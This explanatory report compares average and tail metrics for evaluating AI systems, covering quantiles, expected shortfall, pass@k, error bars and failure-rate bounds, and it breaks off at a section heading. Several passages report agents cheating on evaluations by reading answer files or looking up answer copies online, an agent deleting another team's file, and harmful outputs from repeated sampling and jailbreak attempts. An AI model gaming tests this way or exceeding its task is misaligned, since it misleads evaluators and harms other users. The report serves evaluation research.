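# Choosing tail versus average performance metrics for evaluating AI systems

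## What averages and tail measures record

An evaluation of an AI system can measure how it usually performs, or how often and how badly it fails in rare cases. Published scores mostly measure usual performance. A developer runs the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and reports the share it completes. Safety engineers focus more on rare failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The choice of metric matters because developers work towards whatever number customers, managers or regulators judge them by.

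### From many outcomes to one number

Suppose a system handles many tasks and evaluators assign each one a loss, a number for how bad the outcome was, such as minutes of repair work or money lost. A task that went well has a loss of 0. The distribution of losses shows how often each size of loss occurs. For a system good enough to release, most losses are usually at or near 0, and the few large ones form the tail of the distribution.

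Evaluators reduce the distribution to a single number in several ways. Here, L is the loss on a task drawn at random, and P is probability.

- The mean adds up every possible loss multiplied by its probability: E[L] = Σ P(L = x) × x. Over a set of recorded tasks it is the total loss divided by the number of tasks.
- The median is the middle loss when the tasks stand in order from best to worst.
- The quantile at level a is the smallest loss that at least a share a of tasks do not exceed: q(a) = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ a}. The median is q(0.5) and the 99th percentile is q(0.99). Banks call a quantile of losses "value at risk".
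- Expected shortfall is the mean loss over the worst share s of tasks: ES(s) = (1/s) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − s to 1. Some authors call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
- The tail failure rate is the share of tasks that end in a failure of a stated severity c: P(L ≥ c).
- The worst case is the largest loss found or possible, with no account of how likely it is.

The mean, the median and the success rate all summarise typical performance, but they treat the tail differently. A mean of losses counts a rare disaster at its full size, whereas a success rate counts it as one failed task, the same as a typing error. Rabanser and colleagues observe that evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools) focus on mean success rates, which do not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. Some of the information loss that critics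 blame on averaging therefore happens earlier, when the scorer marks each outcome as a pass or a fail.

### Two systems with the same mean

System A fails on 10% of tasks, and each failure takes 10 minutes to repair. System B fails on 0.1% of tasks, but each failure takes 1,000 minutes to repair, or more than 16 hours. The mean repair time per task is 0.10 × 10 = 1 minute for A and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 minute for B. The median is 0 for both.

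The 99th percentile is the smallest loss that at least 99% of tasks stay within. It is 10 minutes for A, because only 90% of A's tasks lose nothing, and 0 for B, because 99.9% of B's tasks lose nothing. B looks better by this measure. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% is the mean loss across those tasks, which are the ten worst in a typical 1,000. A loses 10 minutes on each of the ten, so its mean is 10. B loses 1,000 minutes on one and nothing on the other nine, so its mean is 100 and A looks better.

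| Measure | System A | System B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, minutes | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Median loss, minutes | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Success rate | 90% | 99.9% | B |
| 99th percentile, minutes | 10 | 0 | B |
| 99.95th percentile, minutes | 10 | 1,000 | A |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1%, minutes | 10 | 100 | A |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10%, minutes | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Rate of failures costing 100 minutes or more | 0% | 0.1% | A |
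| Worst case, minutes | 10 | 1,000 | A |

The term "tail metric" covers several measures, which can rank two systems differently on safety. Even with a single kind of measure, moving from the 99th to the 99.95th percentile can reverse the ranking.

Which system is better depends on who bears the losses. A company with a pool of repair staff pays for about 1,000 minutes of work per 1,000 tasks either way, so the mean is the number it needs. Someone who cannot spare two working days at once is better off with A, while B is better for someone who minds interruptions.

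How much developers can neglect also depends on the measure. If B's failures grew from 1,000 minutes each to 10,000, its 99th percentile would stay at 0. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) made this objection to value at risk, the quantile that banks then used as their standard risk measure. They wrote that a quantile gives the minimum loss among the worst cases, when the natural thing to ask for is the expected loss among them. Bank regulators have since moved from value at risk to expected shortfall.

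Acerbi and Tasche also argue that the risk of two portfolios held together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property they call sub-additivity. Quantiles can violate it. If system B runs eleven independent tasks, the 99th percentile loss is 0 for each, so the eleven add up to 0. But the chance that at least one task fails is 1 − 0.999^11, or about 1.1%, so the 99th percentile of the total loss is 1,000 minutes. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% satisfies sub-additivity here, because it is about 1,005 minutes for the eleven tasks together, less than the 11 × 100 = 1,100 minutes for the tasks taken separately. The problem with quantiles also applies to agents that chain many steps, because every step can have a 99th percentile loss of 0 while the whole job does not.

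Expected shortfall is commonly defined as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile, E[L | L ≥ q]. This shortcut matches the full definition when losses vary continuously, but the two can differ greatly when many tasks share the same loss. B's 99th percentile is 0 and every task has a loss of at least 0, so the shortcut averages all of B's tasks and returns 1 instead of 100. A still scores 10, so the ranking reverses. Acerbi and Tasche's definition avoids this error by removing the surplus cases. Sorting the outcomes and averaging exactly the worst 1% also avoids it. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harm in language models' answers, uses the shortcut with the 95th percentile as its cut-off. Its harm scores are finely graded, so ties may be uncommon. A safety test on which most prompts score exactly 0 would be much more vulnerable to the error.

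A safety metric does not necessarily measure the tail. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time could look fine once the scores are averaged. But their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the mean severity of a violation, and that product is a mean loss. If severity were measured in minutes, A and B would tie. The paper's severity scale instead runs from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1.0 for a high-severity one, so a grave failure counts at most four times as much as a slight one, and B would score well ahead of A. Rabanser and colleagues also report the probability and mean severity of violations separately.

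### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model's tail failures have two sources. Some come from rare inputs that reliably cause errors, such as an unusual date format that the model always misreads. Others come from ordinary inputs that occasionally get a bad output, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. The same prompt can produce thousands of good answers and then a terrible one.

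The elicitation probability, p(x), is the chance that a model produces a specified unwanted behaviour when given a fixed input x. The overall tail failure rate is the average of p(x) over everything users send, Σ P(x) × p(x), where P(x) is the probability that a user sends x. A rate of one in a million can mean that one input in a million always fails, or that every input fails one time in a million. In the second case, a tester who reruns a prompt that failed will almost certainly see a good answer and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

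Most safety tests vary the inputs and take one answer, or a few, to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sampled many answers to each request. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, and compared a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 random ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully in the single-answer test, and 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4.

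Two models that were indistinguishable on a one-answer test thus ended ten percentage points apart. The large figures need careful reading because "at least once in 10,000" is close to a worst case, and any behaviour with a nonzero probability will turn up if the tester asks often enough. An automated judge also marked the answers, and wrongly flagging even one answer in 10,000 would raise the totals. Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations.

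The probability of a harmful output also depends on how the request is worded. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 plain ways, some of these probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

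A model's output can vary between runs even when its sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, is set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting on the models that allowed it, ran every task five times, and still found that agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding differences and changing server load.

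### Why scale matters

If a failure has probability ε on each use, n uses produce nε failures on average. With a failure probability of one in a million and a million uses a day, that is an average of one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, or about 63%, and over a week it rises to 99.9%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures but treat the expected count and the chance of at least one failure as equal, an approximation that holds only when nε is well below 1.

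*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would have happened about 2,500 times a day. The user base has since grown, and Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI* that it rose from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days.

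A user who sends ten messages a day would wait about 270 years, on average, to encounter a failure that occurs once in a million messages. A developer can be dealing with thousands of such failures a day even though nearly all of its users will never encounter one. This difference is a large part of why people disagree about how much these failures should count.

### Human reliability as a yardstick

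Alyssa Vance applied this sort of arithmetic to people in a 2022 essay, which the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) recorded that July. Vance wanted to explain why self-driving cars had stalled while image and text models improved quickly. Vance thought the biggest reason was that machine-learning benchmarks measured average-case performance, while self-driving cars had to match the worst-case performance of humans.

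On MNIST, an easy handwritten-digit recognition test, the top models leveled off at around 99.9% accuracy. The test could hardly measure anything better, because it had only 10,000 images and a handful were ambiguous. American drivers had about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, or ten nines of reliability (99.99999999%). Vance expected AI to reach that level eventually, with each additional nine typically requiring another unit of engineering effort.

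The numbers are rough, as Vance said. The count of nines depends on the unit, since the same death rate gives eight nines per mile and ten per decision, and the figure of 100 decisions per mile is an assumption. Drivers also make many bad decisions that they or the people around them correct in time, so deaths per decision overstate how well people decide. What the essay calls worst-case reliability is a tail failure rate in this report's terms, because it measures how often deaths occur, whereas the worst case ignores frequency. None of this changes the essay's central observation that a test with 10,000 items cannot show whether a system fails once in 10 billion tries.

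Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. These are the company's own comparisons, but an outside study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. The institute had to rely on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily.

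Vance based the comparison on deaths, but whether Waymo differs from ordinary drivers on that outcome remains unsettled. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. The distance is too short because, at Vance's rate of one death per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would average about 2.7 deaths over it and would have none by chance about 7% of the time.

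Language-model agents are much further from that kind of evidence. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen far more than reliability, which they define as consistent, robust and predictable behaviour. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and barely at all on GAIA, a test of general assistance, although the newest models broke rules markedly less often. Each model had 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench, five for each of 26 tasks, so the study was unlikely to detect failures much rarer than one in a hundred. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a widely used gauge of progress, reports the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete 50% or 80% of the time. Both thresholds are below 90%, but they are reporting choices and don't limit how reliably agents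 can complete shorter tasks.

### The question in dispute

In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association of US state highway safety offices, said that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants the public to judge the cars by data over millions of miles instead of a single viral video. This is a good argument against judging a system by its worst case, but not against using tail failure rates. Serious-injury crashes per million miles is one such rate, and it is among the figures on which Waymo does best.

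The harder disagreement is over where developers' effort should go. Judging a system by its tail can pull work away from what most users experience, while judging it by its average can hide the failures that matter most. Determining how often each happens requires evidence about what developers and others do once a measure becomes their target.

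## Measuring typical performance

Typical performance is easier to measure than tail performance. Evaluators choose a population of tasks, weight the tasks by how often they come up in real use, run each one several times, score the runs, and report the mean with its standard error. Each step can introduce errors, and these can be larger than the difference between two competing models' scores.

### Choosing and weighting the tasks

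METR (2026) reported that enlarging the task suite behind its time horizons had shown its researchers how important it is to define the distribution of tasks they want to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how much success rates can depend on the choice of tasks. The company estimated how often coding agents complete its own research tasks unaided, and the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

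The overall mean is Σ w × m, where m is the success rate on one kind of task and w is that kind's share of the work. With equal shares, the three figures average 46%. For a team that spends 80% of its time on monitoring and splits the rest evenly, the mean is 69%. For a team that spends 80% on serving code, it is 31%. Evaluators can take the weights from usage logs. Without logs, they usually count every task equally, which assumes that the mix of tasks in the benchmark matches the mix in use.

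Benchmarks also lean towards tasks that a program can score. METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained and well specified, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks therefore badly overstate what agents do on the job. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as having a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take a person about 4.9 hours. So a year-old model did about as well on five-hour benchmark tasks as OpenAI's newer agents did on two-to-four-hour research tasks.

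Some of that gap probably comes from how each group timed the work. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the task, which it says likely overstates how long an expert would need. Naam is right about the direction of the overstatement, but these numbers aren't enough to determine its size.

### Running and scoring

According to Rabanser and colleagues, agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run. Repeating the runs reduces the uncertainty, though less than one might expect. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a given task. With T tasks drawn at random and K independent runs of each, the variance of the mean score is

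Var(p) / T + E[p(1 − p)] / (T × K).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, which comes from random variation between runs of the same task. The first term comes from which tasks the evaluator happened to sample.

METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each run of a mixed task, running 100 tasks drawn from all three groups once each would give the mean success rate a standard error of 5 percentage points. Running each task five times would reduce it to 4.3, and more runs of the same tasks could not reduce it below 4.1. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 2.2. An evaluator who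 wants only the mean and can get more tasks therefore does better to add tasks than to repeat them, but repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency.

The answer key used to score the runs may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong labels and ambiguous instructions. An agent that did everything right could have scored as low as 52% on the full set. Accuracy rose substantially on the 26 clean tasks. The agents' confidence ratings also looked better, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key marks that answer wrong.

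Scoring errors can also raise an agent's score. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the faults that the study's research group found when it audited its own setup for GAIA, the test of general assistance. The agent could open a file containing the correct answers. File paths contained the benchmark's name, and agents with web access went straight to sites that host copies of the answers. A missing software import had the opposite effect, making the agent fail every task that involved a spreadsheet.

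NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for the use of information that the test was not meant to provide. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. METR uses both software and people to search its runs for cheating, and several reviewers settle the final scores. This checking is part of why a METR evaluation takes at least a week or two.

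### Error bars

For n independent results with success rate p, the standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a system that succeeds on 80% of 100 tasks, this is 4 percentage points, so a 95% interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from roughly 72% to 88%. A score of 84% by a second system on another 100 tasks is therefore not enough to show that the second system is better. If both systems attempt the same tasks, evaluators should calculate the standard error from the task-by-task differences. This is usually smaller than the standard error of the difference when the systems attempt separate tasks, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both.

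The formula fails when results come in clusters. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 results, and at 80% success the formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points. But if all five runs of a task always agree, there are only 26 independent results and the standard error is 7.8 points. The same problem occurs when a test has several questions about one passage or several scenarios in one simulated office. When clusters are of equal size, the usual remedy is to average within each cluster and divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of clusters.

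Readers also need to check what an error bar represents. Rabanser and colleagues use error bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide as a 95% interval. Very low failure rates need different bounds, because the formula gives a standard error of zero when no failures are observed. Standard errors also don't account for a faulty answer key or an unrepresentative set of tasks, and a larger sample of the same kind of tasks reduces the standard error without correcting either problem.

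### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures use repeated runs to say more than the mean does. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose agent handles the same request for many customers. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that, given the same facts and policy, approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two.

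Evaluators don't know p, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives a biased answer. They can instead run the task n times, with n at least k, count the c successes, and use

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The second formula is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Each such set had probability p^k of succeeding throughout, so the average over sets is right in expectation. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% gives 64%, which is too high on average, because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its square. Five runs can't give an estimate of pass^8 at all without further assumptions.

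Two agents might both succeed on 90% of attempts, the first with a 90% chance of success on every task and the second by always succeeding on 90% of tasks and always failing on the rest.

| Measure | 90% chance on every task | 90% of tasks always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

These agents have the same mean, but their owners would have to treat them very differently. Retrying fixes nearly all of the first agent's failures, if someone notices them. The second agent's failures can't be fixed by retrying, but its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

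A common shortcut for estimating pass^k is to raise the mean success rate to the power k. This gives 43% for both agents in the table, which is right only for the first. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, the shortcut understates pass^k, because averaging p^k across tasks gives a larger number than averaging p first and then raising the result to the power k. The error can be large. METR runs each task six times, and its GPT-5 agent succeeded about half the time on tasks of around two hours, so the shortcut gives a pass^6 below 2%. But the agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third of those tasks, so the true figure is at least around 33%.

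Attempts at a single task may also fail together. If a booking tool is down one day in ten and the agent using it never fails otherwise, each attempt has a 90% chance of success. Eight attempts will all succeed 90% of the time if they are made on the same day, but only 43% of the time if they are made on eight separate days. The unbiased formulas don't help here because they also assume independent runs. An evaluator who does every run in one afternoon will probably miss the outage, so the runs should be spread over time as real use is.

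### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so they defined twelve metrics in four dimensions. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − mean difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
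| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − mean edit distance between the runs' action sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the mean of standard deviation ÷ mean for costs such as time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool errors ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
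| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − mean gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident of the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)², with success as 1 and failure as 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − mean severity among tasks with a violation |

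The overall score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is measured by the Brier score alone, and safety is reported separately. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 clean τ-bench tasks five times. The researchers then reworded every instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed names and data formats. They asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, and had GPT-4o judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

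Overall reliability rose slightly over 24 months of releases, but the results differed between dimensions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, yet some lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded the request, especially on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA, which means that a model's confidence could roughly match its overall accuracy without separating the tasks it got right from those it got wrong. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common rule violation.

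The reliability gain looks small partly because of the scale. In Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable agent has 74.6% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.87. Weak agents can score high on reliability because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and the robustness ratios compare it only with its own poor baseline. This leaves strong agents little room to score higher. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 58% smaller than the least accurate agent's on reliability and 70% smaller on accuracy. The improvement in reliability is still the smaller of the two, but the difference is less than the raw scores suggest.

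An earlier version of the outcome formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, even one with four successes in five runs, because the researchers had divided one kind of variance by another. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the corrected formula gives that task 0.36. It still produces scores that are too high on average when there are few runs. An agent that flips a coin on every task should score 0 but averages 0.2 over five runs.

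Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks with one software setup each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and made subjective choices about the metrics. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. They warn that developers could game the scores. Outcome consistency seems especially easy to game, because an agent can raise it by failing the same tasks every time.

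The study is also becoming outdated. In late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models, so it is unclear whether reliability still lags in the current generation.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

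To calculate its time horizons, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the agent's results. With t as the human time and h as the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). Take an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours. Its 80% horizon is 75 minutes if b is 1, and 19 minutes if b is 0.5.

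Metavert, which read the values from METR's data file in October, notes that the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon and is more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over without review. The 50% estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's is 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

METR publishes no 99% horizon. For the five-hour agent, the same curve would put it at about three minutes if b is 1 and about two seconds if b is 0.5, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR says that a real measurement would need many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but it doesn't help estimate how long the 99% horizon is.

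The curve's shape is doubtful even at moderate success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon in the flat range is also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in success rate moves it a long way.

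METR is running out of long tasks, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Rates of bad behaviour are averages too

A published rate of misbehaviour is usually a mean over a chosen set of scenarios, though it may look like a tail measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports for 20 models the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

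*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Rankings are less certain when the rates are closer. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just outside that interval.

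An average of 0.8% might mean that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembles that scenario would face a rate 25 times the published one. The rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a similar benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, and the next model had 39%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, six models had rates of 4.1% or below. Neither benchmark measures how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because neither weights its scenarios by how often they arise there.

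Gray Swan also reports the chance that an attacker gets help with chemical weapons in one attempt, which is pass@1 from the attacker's side. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4%. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about half the time. Some requests are probably much easier to get through than others. In that case, the chance of success within 50 attempts, averaged over requests, would be lower than half, but an attacker who found an easy request would need far fewer than 50 attempts.

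## Measuring rare failures directly

The simplest way to measure a tail failure rate is to run the system many times on typical inputs and count the failures. Evaluators can do this without a theory of where failures come from. But a rare failure may never turn up in the test, so they first need to know how much they can infer from a test without failures.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen n clean runs can ask how large p could be before such a result had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

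p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note written for surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and warns against calling a technique safe because no patient has yet come to harm.

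If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

When some runs do fail, evaluators can use the exact binomial interval. For k failures in n runs, its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would:

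Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.025,

with j running from k to n for the lower limit and from 0 to k for the upper one.

| Failures in 100,000 runs | Exact 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The interval in the first row ends at 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. Precision depends on how many failures the evaluator has seen, and hardly at all on the number of clean runs. With ten failures, the upper end of the interval is almost four times the lower end.

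All of this assumes that the runs are independent and the inputs match real use. If an evaluator runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and failures come from inputs that fail every time, then 3,000 runs without a failure count as only 100 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model and had its successor write the next reply, so that the inputs were realistic. OpenAI says this method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

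Finding unknown kinds of failure is harder still. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 of its replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would suggest a bound of about 1 in 230,000, but their detection threshold was about 1 in 35,000. This was because they relied on the audit to notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours.

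Outside researchers don't have these logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. That sample gave them a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%. Their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rates 95% of the time, but were much worse for behaviours tied to agentic work.

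An upper bound on the failure rate is also a poor substitute for a best guess. If one system has no failures in 3,000 runs and a rival has 60 in 100,000, their 95% upper bounds are about 1 and 0.74 failures per 1,000 runs. A buyer who compares these bounds would pick the rival, even though the first system's record is mild evidence that it is safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them to make decisions.

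They prefer a Bayesian estimate that starts from what is already known, such as the failure rate of the system's predecessor. A prior can instead be chosen to express ignorance, but there are several ways to do this, and they give different estimates. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a uniform prior gives a mean estimate of about 1 in 3,000, while the Jeffreys prior, which Williams and colleagues used, gives about 1 in 6,000.

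### Telling two systems apart

To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each system. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Difference to detect | Runs of each system |
|---|---|
| 80% against 82% success | About 6,000 |
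| 1 against 2 failures in 10,000 | About 235,000 |
| 1 against 1.1 failures in 10,000 | About 16 million |
| 1 against 2 failures in a million | About 24 million |

The first two rows understate how much harder it is to measure changes in the tail. Going from 80% to 82% success removes a tenth of the failures, whereas going from 2 failures in 10,000 to 1 removes half of them. The third row shows roughly how much testing it takes to detect a one-tenth change in the tail failure rate.

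Few evaluators can run enough trials to compare rare failure rates reliably. Suppose they run two systems 10,000 times each, and the true failure rates are 1 and 2 in 10,000. The better system will show fewer failures 61% of the time, the two will tie 21% of the time, and the worse system will show fewer failures the remaining 18% of the time.

A leaderboard makes this worse. If 20 systems all have a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and get 10,000 runs each, about seven will show no failures, and there is an 80% chance that at least one will show three or more. Readers would see some systems ranked well above others even though their true failure rates are identical. Rankings by tail failure rate are therefore often noise, unless failures are fairly common or the gaps between systems are very large, as the gap was between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

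The true failure rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across OpenAI's releases and found that the median variation within one model's time in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the change between models was larger for the kinds that varied most. The researchers note that updates to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison, but those updates affect customers too. A ranking based on one week of traffic may therefore not hold the next week.

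### When the judge errs more often than the system

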